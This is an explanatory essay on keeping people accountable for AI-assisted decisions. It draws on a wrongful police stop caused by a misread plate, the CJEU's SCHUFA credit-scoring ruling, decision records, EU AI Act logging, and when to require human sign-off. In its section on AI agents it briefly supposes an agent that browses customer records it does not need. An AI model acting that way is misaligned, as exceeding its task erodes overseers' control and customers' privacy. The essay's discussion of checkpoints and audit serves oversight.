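# Keeping people answerable for AI-assisted decisions: human sign-off, published enforcement figures and outside audit

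## What it means to answer for a decision a machine helped make

Accountability for an AI-assisted decision is the duty to explain it to someone who can question it and impose consequences. In these decisions, software flags, scores or recommends and people act on the result, as when police stop a driver, an insurer refuses a claim or a platform closes an account. Usually one organisation (the developer) builds the system and another (the deployer), such as a police department, uses it to make or support decisions about people. The main practices meant to keep both answerable are sign-off (a named person must approve an action before it goes ahead), publication of what the system led to, and audit by outsiders.

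### A misread plate

On the night of 30 March 2009 Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car fitted with an automatic licence-plate reader, a camera system that compares passing plates with a list of wanted vehicles. The reader misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the list, and raised an alert. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, a federal appeals court opinion by Judge William Sessions (2014), describes what happened next. The officers in the camera car could not make out the plate in a dark, blurred photograph, and they had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to others. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was patrolling nearby, saw that the first three characters of Green's plate matched. He followed her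 but did not read the rest, even when he stopped behind her at a red light. Once backup arrived he pulled her over. At least four officers drew their guns, and Kim had her kneel and handcuffed her. He checked the full plate only after searching her and the car. By Green's account the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

She learned the reason from the officers' conversation. One asked if the digit wasn't a seven, and another answered "three five zero", according to the ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*.

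The department knew that its plate readers made such mistakes. It trained officers to read the plate by eye and confirm that the number was on the wanted list before stopping a car. An officer in the camera car had asked for the second check, but nobody had read the plate by eye, and no policy assigned that job to either the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop. The trial judge called Kim's assumption that a colleague had looked a reasonable, good-faith mistake and dismissed Green's suit. The appeals court held that a jury could find otherwise and sent the case back.

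Stops like this one still happen. In February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, handcuffed a couple after a misread, Carscoops reported. WFAE's *York County man held at gunpoint after Flock camera mistake, lawsuit says* (2026) describes a suit filed in June 2026 over a similar stop.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined accountability in his 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements may be useful, but it is not accountability under this definition. Much later writing about AI relies on it.

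In Green's case the court was a forum, Kim and the city were actors, and damages were a possible consequence. Other forums could have asked about different things: a city council about policy, an inspector about procedure, and a newspaper about any part of the case. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum judges by different criteria and wants different information.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting and debate. Bovens also requires the possibility of a sanction, since without it an actor merely hands over information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", however, because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still win redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Transparency alone does not meet his definition. A police department that posts its alert totals on a website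 is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody has standing to question those totals.

The actor can be as hard to identify as the forum. Many people contribute to decisions in large organisations, which Bovens, following earlier writers, calls the problem of many hands. He says a forum can respond in four ways, by holding to account the organisation itself, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual for what that person did. He thinks the last approach is the most morally adequate, but it works only if someone can trace who did what. Green combined the individual and organisational approaches by suing Kim personally and the city for its customs. Both mattered because the policy was missing, and when a department never assigns a check, it is hard to blame any one officer for skipping it.

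### Cause, blame and liability

A misread digit caused Green's stop, but a court cannot call on the camera to explain the error. In larger failures too, the party that answers for a harm can differ from whatever caused it. Joshua Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed when it tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup and active copies ran the same code, so both failed, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself at a direct cost of about $370 million. Investigators traced the failure to the exact calculation but held no individual directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had each been in a position to expose the fault and none had. The European Space Agency still had to answer for the loss, and engineering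 practice changed as a result.

Moral blame is a judgement about a person's choices, which people can make about themselves in private, while accountability requires an outsider who asks for answers. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, point out that either can exist without the other. Under strict liability, where the law makes someone pay for a harm regardless of fault, an organisation must answer for the harm even if it is not to blame. A person can also be at fault and have nobody to answer to.

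Legal liability is narrower still, because it is only one kind of consequence that one kind of forum can impose. The trial judge's ruling for Kim, had it stood, would have ended the question of damages. San Francisco would not have learned from it why nobody read the plate, and the department would still have had to explain that to the public.

### When nobody seems to be in control, and when the wrong person is blamed

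In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that no one can be held responsible for some of the harms learning machines cause. He reasons that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual specifies is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from that specification. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

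Machines that keep learning in use disrupt this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so no one could have predicted what it would do. Because such a system learns by trial and error, it cannot work without making some errors. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

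Matthias's argument is stronger about blame than about accountability. The manufacturer may not be to blame for that half-hour, but whoever chose to install a learning elevator can still be made to explain the choice and pay for its results. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning. The gap also does not describe most misread plates. The San Francisco police knew that their readers made errors, and Kim admitted that he would have had no reasonable suspicion for the stop if he had known the full plate number.

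Having a human expert confirm every output is an obvious fix, but Matthias rejects it for another of his examples, a lung-cancer test meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. His objection holds when software replaces an absent expert, but it is much weaker when software only flags a car for a police officer to look at.

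Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described the opposite failure, in which one person bears too much responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it.

Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she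 objects that the headline left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Kim fits the pattern only partly. He had the time and the clear view that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked, but a judgement against him alone would have left the department still without a rule. A reviewer, the person who gives or refuses sign-off, can be in a much worse position. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine one who approves three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system that freezes accounts. They argue that the lender still answers for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed check. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the lender and the reviewer.

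### Where the human stands

People often answer worries about automation by saying there is a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields that give the human different jobs: preventing harm in aviation, authorising force with autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback in machine learning. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that people now use the phrase mostly to suggest safety, without saying what the human does.

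- **In the loop:** nothing happens until a person acts. An officer must confirm the plate before any stop.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A bank's software blocks payments, and an analyst can release them.
- **Over the loop:** a person sets the aims and limits of the whole system and reviews its results in bulk. A city council looks at a year of stops and decides whether to keep the cameras.

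Singapore's data-protection commission (PDPC) treats a human "over the loop" and a human "on the loop" as the same thing in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, giving the example of a driver who changes a satnav's route on the way. Separating the two roles is more useful because they fail differently. Darapaneni and colleagues list the danger as rubber-stamping for a person in the loop, fading vigilance for a person on the loop, and late discovery of harm to individuals for a person over the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the taxonomy of Baum and Laux, who go further and reserve "oversight" for the person on the loop, who can correct a process that would run without them. On that view, an officer who must approve each stop is part of the decision, and someone else has to oversee the officer.

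One psychological cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. An officer who hears that the wanted plate belongs to a grey truck and stops a burgundy Lexus anyway may be showing this bias, though the city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested stolen plates. Experiments have found the bias even in experienced radiologists. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, concludes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score.

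### Counting the errors

How much harm such deference does depends on how often the machine is wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that. Suppose a plate reader scans 100,000 cars, of which 100 are stolen. It flags 90 of the stolen cars and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that deserve a flag | 100 of 100,000 cars, or 0.1% |
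| False positive | A case the system flags wrongly | Each of about 100 ordinary cars flagged as stolen |
| Recall | Share of cases deserving a flag that the system flags | 90 of 100 stolen cars, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that the system flags rightly | 90 of about 190 alerts, or 47% |

The reader handles 99.9% of ordinary cars correctly, but more than half of its alerts are wrong because so few cars are stolen. If *b* is the base rate (the share of cars that are stolen), *r* is recall and *f* is the share of ordinary cars wrongly flagged, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If only 10 of the 100,000 cars are stolen and nothing else changes, precision drops to about 8%, and an officer who treats every alert as a stolen car would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

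Developers can usually trade one kind of error for another. The builders of Matthias's lung-cancer test made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false positives, which cause healthy patients expense and distress. That may well be the right choice for a cancer test, but it is far harder to defend for an alert that leads to drawn guns. In either case, a person chose the setting and can be asked why.

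### Why sign-off, publication and audit need one another

Sign-off can stop a harm before it happens. If San Francisco had required the officer making a stop to read out the whole plate first, Kim would have had no grounds to stop Green. But automation bias weakens sign-off by making reviewers too ready to trust the system, and they see only the cases it shows them. They cannot tell how many stolen cars the plate reader missed, and they may never learn which of their approvals were mistaken.

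An outcome audit, which checks what a system's decisions did to people, can find this out by following up the stops and sampling the cars that raised no alert. Kroll notes that engineers have long combined rules fixed in advance with records that allow an audit afterwards, because rules alone fail where applying them takes judgement. But the audit comes too late for someone already in handcuffs, and auditors often cannot compel a remedy. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and audit offices expose failures and then depend on parliaments to press for change.

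A parliament or city council can press for answers only if it knows what the auditors found. Publication provides that information and shows whether anyone carried out the checks. Without an outside audit, published figures are still the deployer's own account of itself, and without human sign-off, they record harms that nobody had the job of preventing. If San Francisco's elected supervisors had had audited counts of license plate misreads and the stops that followed, they could have asked whose job it was to read the plate before Denise Green ever drove down Mission Street.

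## Naming who answers and keeping the record

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a German bank for a €7,000 loan and the bank refuses. Four parties contributed to the refusal. A developer built a statistical model that estimates how likely people are to repay. A credit-scoring company ran the model on its data about her and sold the bank the result, a 91% chance of repayment. The bank had decided to refuse anyone below 93%. An employee looked at the screen and confirmed the refusal.

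| Party | What it controls | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design and training data | How the model turns facts about a person into a score, and how often it erred in tests |
| Scoring company | The data about the applicant, and which version of the model runs | Which facts lowered her score and where they came from |
| Bank | The cut-off, and whether to use scores at all | Why 91% was too low |
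| Employee | The final confirmation, if the bank allows any other answer | What was on the screen and why they agreed |

The bank's part is easy to overlook because a cut-off looks like a technical setting. If the bank gains *g* when a borrower repays and loses *l* when one defaults, it breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of €700 and a loss of €6,300, that is 90%. Lending to this woman would earn the bank about €70 on average, so it refused her only because it wanted a margin of three points above break-even. It may have had a good reason for that margin, such as doubts about the score's accuracy, but neither the developer nor the scoring company can explain it.

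In practice, the chain of parties involved is often longer. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* adds cloud companies and the makers of general-purpose models, and notes that sometimes no single party controls the configuration and updates.

### When the score is the decision

In a chain like this, each party can send the applicant to the next one. That happened to a woman whom court papers call OQ. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in her case in 2023. Lawyers usually call the ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), SCHUFA, after the German scoring company involved.

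A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

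Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU held that "decision" can include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is an automated decision. The scoring company may then produce it only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

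The court's practical argument was that OQ could not enforce her right to an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to tell her how it had reached her score, and the lender could not tell her because lenders generally do not have that information.

The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used it. A lender that weighs scores against payslips and often lends despite a low score may therefore fall outside the ruling, while one whose employees merely click "confirm" probably falls within it. The lender's override rate, the share of machine recommendations that its reviewers reject, helps distinguish the two. If employees approve only ten of every thousand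 applicants whom the software recommends refusing, the lender will struggle to argue that people make its decisions.

### An owner who can stop the system

SCHUFA concerns which company must explain a decision. Inside the bank, a particular person must still answer questions about the decision and have the power to act on the answers. An organisation chart does not establish who that person is. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what a deployer should be able to produce: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that require intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

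The bank can start with an inventory of the systems it uses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes such inventories in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An entry can include a system's purpose, its permitted and prohibited uses, its suppliers, its known limitations and the people accountable for it. Some large banks keep the inventory in dedicated software, and some with fewer systems use spreadsheets. The report offers a menu of practices, none of them binding.

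Each entry should name one owner and a deputy. The owner needs control over whatever they will have to explain. For the loan score, that suggests the head of consumer lending, who can change the cut-off, rather than the engineer who maintains the connection to the scoring company. The FSB also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch not be the people who designed it.

The bank should state in writing, before anything goes wrong, that the owner can stop the system, since halting a lending system costs money and colleagues will object. The appointment could say, for example, that the owner may suspend automated refusals without asking anyone if refusals rise by a third in a week with no change in the applicants. It should also say who handles applications in the meantime. The owner need not stop everything, as the FSB's examples range from complete shutdown to a gradual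 return to human operation. The bank could keep approving high-scoring applicants while staff examine the rest by hand. A rehearsal would show whether it has enough staff to do this.

An owner cannot use a stop control that the developer never built. For this reason, Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act fall on both developers, who have to make control possible, and deployers, who have to exercise it. Some lawyers, however, read one of the main provisions as binding developers alone.

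### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation already attaches duties to named individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a Statement of Responsibilities defines each senior manager's part of the business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the manager must take reasonable steps to keep that part under effective control and compliant with regulatory requirements. A regulator asking about a pattern of wrongful loan refusals can therefore begin with the manager responsible for consumer lending, without working out which employee handled each application. Because the duty is to take reasonable steps, one wrong refusal does not automatically put the manager in breach.

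The regime deals with Bovens's problem of many hands by settling who will answer for harm before it occurs. This works less well when a system crosses departments. The loan score may involve the managers responsible for lending, technology, data and purchasing, and Addleshaw Goddard lists deciding which of them are responsible among the first questions in applying the regime to AI. A firm loses much of the benefit if it waits until something goes wrong to decide.

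The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has not written a separate rulebook for AI. It says that relying on the existing regime, and on its Consumer Duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, has been critical to keeping pace with the technology. In July 2026 it published a review led by Sheldon Mills, whose brief included more autonomous systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review called Britain's principles-based framework a credible foundation. The review also concluded that regulators can no longer supervise firms only one by one, because firms share AI suppliers and the associated risks. If twenty banks use the same scoring model and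 it misjudges people, the senior manager at each bank may still have taken reasonable steps.

Firms still complain that they do not know what counts as enough. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in AI, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

Regulators have grown more sceptical of having a person review every decision. Industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that existing control concepts were under strain as AI moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, Bank of England and FSB officials questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The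 FSB likewise wrote in its June report that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring.

Their position makes sense for high volumes, where an employee who confirms hundreds of refusals a day may add little. The FSB still suggests individual approval for decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. The senior manager also risks becoming a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, and taking the blame for decisions that nobody examined. Someone who answers for thousands of decisions without seeing them needs a reliable record of each.

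### The decision record

Unlike an inventory, which describes a system, a decision record holds the facts needed to reconstruct what happened to one person. Many companies do not record enough of these facts. Piernot writes that firms connecting to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the thresholds and any later processing of the result. Suppliers update or replace their models, so a system that a bank tested in the spring may behave differently by autumn. Without a version number, it may be impossible to tell which version produced a refusal.

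For the woman in the example, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Income of €2,900 a month; one existing loan; one unpaid phone bill of €340, from the scoring company's file |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since 3 March 2026 |
| Threshold | 93%; the head of consumer lending raised it from 90% on 2 February 2026 |
| Output | 91%; recommendation to refuse |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, recommendation and income, but not the phone bill |
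| Time taken | 40 seconds |
| Decision | Refused by M. Weber, 12 May 2026, 14:06 |
| Reason | "Score below cut-off" |
| Later reversal | 19 June 2026: the bill belonged to another person with the same name; new score 95%; loan approved |

Weber could not have questioned the phone bill even by taking longer than 40 seconds, because the screen did not show it. The bank needs to change the screen, and the scoring company needs to find out how it mixed up two people. The head of consumer lending has a separate question to answer about the threshold, because the woman would have got her loan at the old cut-off despite the mistake. The reason Weber gave is nearly useless because it only repeats the output and gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

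The bank should add the reversal to the record and leave the original entries unchanged. If it overwrites "refused" with "approved", the mistake disappears from any later count of errors. It should also store the model's score, because it may be unable to rerun the model once the supplier has retired that version.

The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they handled personal data lawfully, but forbids them to keep records that identify people for longer than necessary. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the score in dispute. Erasure may have been what OQ wanted, but it can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A lender can reduce this conflict by keeping the record until the applicant's time to challenge a refusal has passed, restricting who can see it, and then deleting it.

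### When an AI agent takes the steps

The record needs further entries when the bank uses an AI agent, which is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Suppose an agent collects the documents, orders the score and drafts the refusal letter. If it works through Weber's login, the log will show Weber doing all of it. The FSB therefore recommends giving each agent its own identifier and documenting the data and tools it used, its key intermediate steps and the final outcome, including what the agent counted as success. An agent that looks through customer records it does not need may be exceeding its task, even if the letter is correct.

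The record also has to show whose authority the agent used, what that authority covered and who approved the step. For the refusal letter, the entry could read: "Agent 17, acting for M. Weber; permitted until 31 July 2026 to order scores and draft letters, not to send refusals; Weber approved sending at 14:06."

*Response to Consultation*, an individual's submission to the FSB, argues that ordinary logs show what happened but not who authorised it or whether it was within scope. Its author, Erik P, who has patent applications in related technology, proposes a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before each high-impact action, the checkpoint would verify the agent's identity, its permission and whether its configuration still matches the approved one. It would then issue a receipt, whether it allowed or blocked the action. Each receipt would contain a hash of the previous one, a short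 code computed from that receipt's contents, so an altered receipt would no longer match the hash in the next. The checkpoint would not ensure that a permitted action is wise, so an agent allowed to send refusals could still send many wrong ones, each with a valid receipt.

The FSB also suggests logging a generative model's written reasoning to help explain its outputs. Erik P leaves this reasoning out of the receipts, and notes elsewhere in the submission that developers resist controls they think will expose how their products work. The omission matters little for establishing responsibility, because a model's written reasoning cannot prove that anyone authorised a payment and may not reflect what produced the output.

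### Owing an explanation without holding the evidence

Even a conscientious bank cannot record facts it never receives. Piernot finds that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as the CJEU recognised of lenders in SCHUFA. The bank can demand that evidence most effectively before it signs the contract. The FSB recommends terms that give financial institutions access, audit and information rights over their AI suppliers, along with provisions on data quality, security and termination. For the loan score, those general headings could become five specific duties for the scoring company:

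- to send the model version and the main factors behind the score with every score;
- to tell the bank before it changes the model, and keep a log of changes;
- to keep the evidence for as long as an applicant can challenge a refusal, even if the contract ends sooner;
- to answer questions about a disputed score within a fixed number of days;
- to let the bank pass the explanation to the applicant and show regulators the underlying evidence, with narrow protection for trade secrets.

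A small bank may not be able to get such terms from a dominant supplier. It could join other customers in a pooled audit, which the FSB suggests, or rely on the supplier's published description of its model, although the FSB warns that these descriptions are generally not tailored to finance. If the bank still has too little information, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or limiting the system to low-risk uses. It says an institution may decide not to use the system if none of these brings the risk within acceptable limits. The FSB also mentions indemnities, under which the supplier covers certain losses, but these don't tell an applicant why the bank refused her.

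### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the resulting logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must deployers, such as banks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a bank still needs a contract to get the logs held by its supplier.

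The Act requires more detailed logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. This rule would not cover a stop like Denise Green's, because a licence plate is not biometric data.

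None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until December 2027, European credit applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

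Six months is also short for a dispute about a loan. The Act requires a longer period where a system's purpose calls for one, but a bank that kept records for only the minimum period could lose the evidence before anyone ruled on a complaint. The Hesse commissioner took almost 20 months to reject OQ's complaint, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after she filed it.

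## Choosing which actions wait for a human

A good record helps an organisation explain and correct a mistake, but some harms are done before anyone reads it. Human sign-off can prevent those harms, though it takes staff time and delays action. An organisation that requires sign-off for everything will soon have reviewers clicking through hundreds of cases a day, so it has to choose which actions wait, mainly by considering whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards.

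### When a harm becomes permanent

Irreversibility is hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Some permanent losses are also trivial, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, and even a felled forest can sometimes grow back at a cost. Asking whether anyone can undo the harm, how soon, and at whose cost makes the idea precise enough to use for decisions about people.

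Suppose software at a benefits agency confuses a tenant with someone who has a job, and stops her housing benefit of $1,100 a month on 1 March. She appeals. On 20 June the agency admits the mistake, pays her everything it withheld and records the error as fully corrected. But she could not pay her rent for March, April or May, and her landlord evicted her on 28 May. The back payment does not return her flat or cover the interest on the money she borrowed. The cut became irreversible because the appeal ended three weeks after the eviction. If the agency had decided it in six weeks, she might have kept her home.

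The agency could therefore prevent this harm without adding a reviewer, by deciding appeals faster or paying claimants while they wait. If the agency can afford either measure, it is often better than sign-off because it also protects people whose cases a reviewer would get wrong.

Small reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose software tidying a company's storage deletes the three copies of a file one at a time. After the first or second deletion, anyone can restore the file from a remaining copy. The third command looks the same as the first, but it destroys the file. Repeated $40 deductions from a benefit can lead to an eviction in the same way. An agency that judges each action separately will miss this, so it also needs to keep a running total. It might require a person to review a case once deductions reach $300 in three months.

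### What waiting is worth

The economic argument for treating irreversible actions differently comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example, as Sunstein retells it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to clear-cutting. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it, they cannot undo it. When they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

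*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the argument in a two-period model. Suppose logging earns $10 million this year and preservation earns $6 million. Next year the cleared land will be worth $60 million. The standing forest will be worth either $100 million or $10 million, with equal probability, and a survey may reveal which.

| Choice this year | Total value with no survey | Total value if the survey reports before next year's choice |
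|---|---|---|
| Log | 10 + 60 = $70 million | 10 + 60 = $70 million |
| Preserve | 6 + 60 = $66 million | 6 + (½ × 100 + ½ × 60) = $86 million |

Without a survey, the authorities can only go by the standing forest's average value of $55 million. They would log next year anyway, so they may as well log now. A survey would let them keep the forest if it proved valuable and log it if not, which makes preserving it this year better by $16 million.

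The option value is the $20 million that the survey adds to the value of preserving the forest. It equals E[max(*S*, *C*)] − max(E[*S*], E[*C*]), where *S* is next year's value of the standing forest, *C* is next year's value of the cleared land, and E is the average over possible outcomes. It is never negative, because someone who learns the values can always ignore them and choose as before. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning from the net value of preservation. In the example, the net value is $4 million lower because preserving the forest gives up $4 million this year.

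Option value is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example of a Mexican mountainside where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits of development at $3.11 billion and those of preservation at $0.76 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so immediate development made sense only if it brought in at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

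Sign-off applies the same reasoning on a smaller scale, with a second period that may begin ten minutes after the first. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains that the argument works only if there is an opportunity to gather new information. A benefits officer who phones the tenant before stopping her payments may learn that she has no job, but an officer who sees only the software's recommendation learns nothing by waiting, much like the bank employee whose screen left out the disputed phone bill.

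### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows which actions deserve a review. Let *p* be the probability that the software is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches an error, *L* the loss that nobody can later recover, and *k* the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the expected loss per case is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, plus the cost *k*. Review is therefore worthwhile when

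*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the benefits software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and a wrongful cut costs a claimant $5,000 that back payments don't cover. Review is then worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $15 a case. If a review costs $4, the agency should require it. Over 10,000 cases, the agency would spend $40,000 to prevent 30 of the 50 errors, saving claimants $150,000.

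If the agency restores wrongly stopped benefits within days and a claimant loses only $200 in bank charges and wasted time, review saves just $0.60 a case, less than a sixth of its $4 cost. Reviewing every case would break even at a loss of about $1,333. Even with a $200 loss, review would be worth its cost in cases where the chance of error is above 3.3%. The agency could send only those to a person, for instance when the name on a payslip doesn't quite match the claimant's.

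The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only its own expenses, say $500 to handle an appeal, review appears to be worth $1.50 and the agency will drop it. The calculation should also include the claimant's $5,000 loss, which isn't in the agency's budget but would be if the law required the agency to compensate her.

The cost of review also includes the cost of rejecting correct recommendations. If reviewers reject 1% of correct recommendations, and each mistake costs $100, that adds about $1 to the $4.

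A bigger weakness is that the formula treats each case separately. If a faulty update stops 5,000 benefits overnight, the agency will not restore them all within days, and many of the $200 losses will grow to $5,000. Limiting how many benefits the software can stop in a day guards against this better than reviewing each case.

Some losses also have no sensible price. Sunstein observes that people who mourn an extinct species see their loss as different in kind from losing a large sum of money, and he calls such losses incommensurable. The same is true of a death, and lawmakers often deal with such losses by requiring human judgement whatever it costs.

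### When errors become rare

The calculation above treats the reviewers' catch rate as fixed. In practice, reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. For example, a better model might cut the agency's error rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, while the reviewers' catch rate falls by half because they have come to trust the model.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Value of review per case, for a $5,000 loss | Errors per 10,000 cases that reach claimants |
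|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | $15 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 60% | $6 | 8 |
| 0.2% | 30% | $3 | 14 |

The software now makes 60% fewer errors, but the number reaching claimants has fallen by only 30%. Review is no longer worth its $4 cost, although an agency that still assumed a 60% catch rate would think it was. But abolishing review would let 20 errors in every 10,000 cases reach claimants, as many as before the software improved.

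If the catch rate falls in proportion to the error rate, the value of review falls with the square of the error rate. In this example, review would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell below about 0.26%, rather than 0.13% with a constant catch rate. The agency therefore has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can also send reviewers only the riskier cases, where errors are common enough to keep them alert.

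### Lines that governments have drawn

Governments generally decide in advance which classes of actions need human approval. Depending on the rule, a person may have to approve a type of system, each output it produces, or only the outputs that hurt someone.

The firmest limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, in a political statement with no means of verification. In June 2026 a US Senate committee proposed a draft law that would bar the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could still make the decision personally while relying on targets that software had picked.

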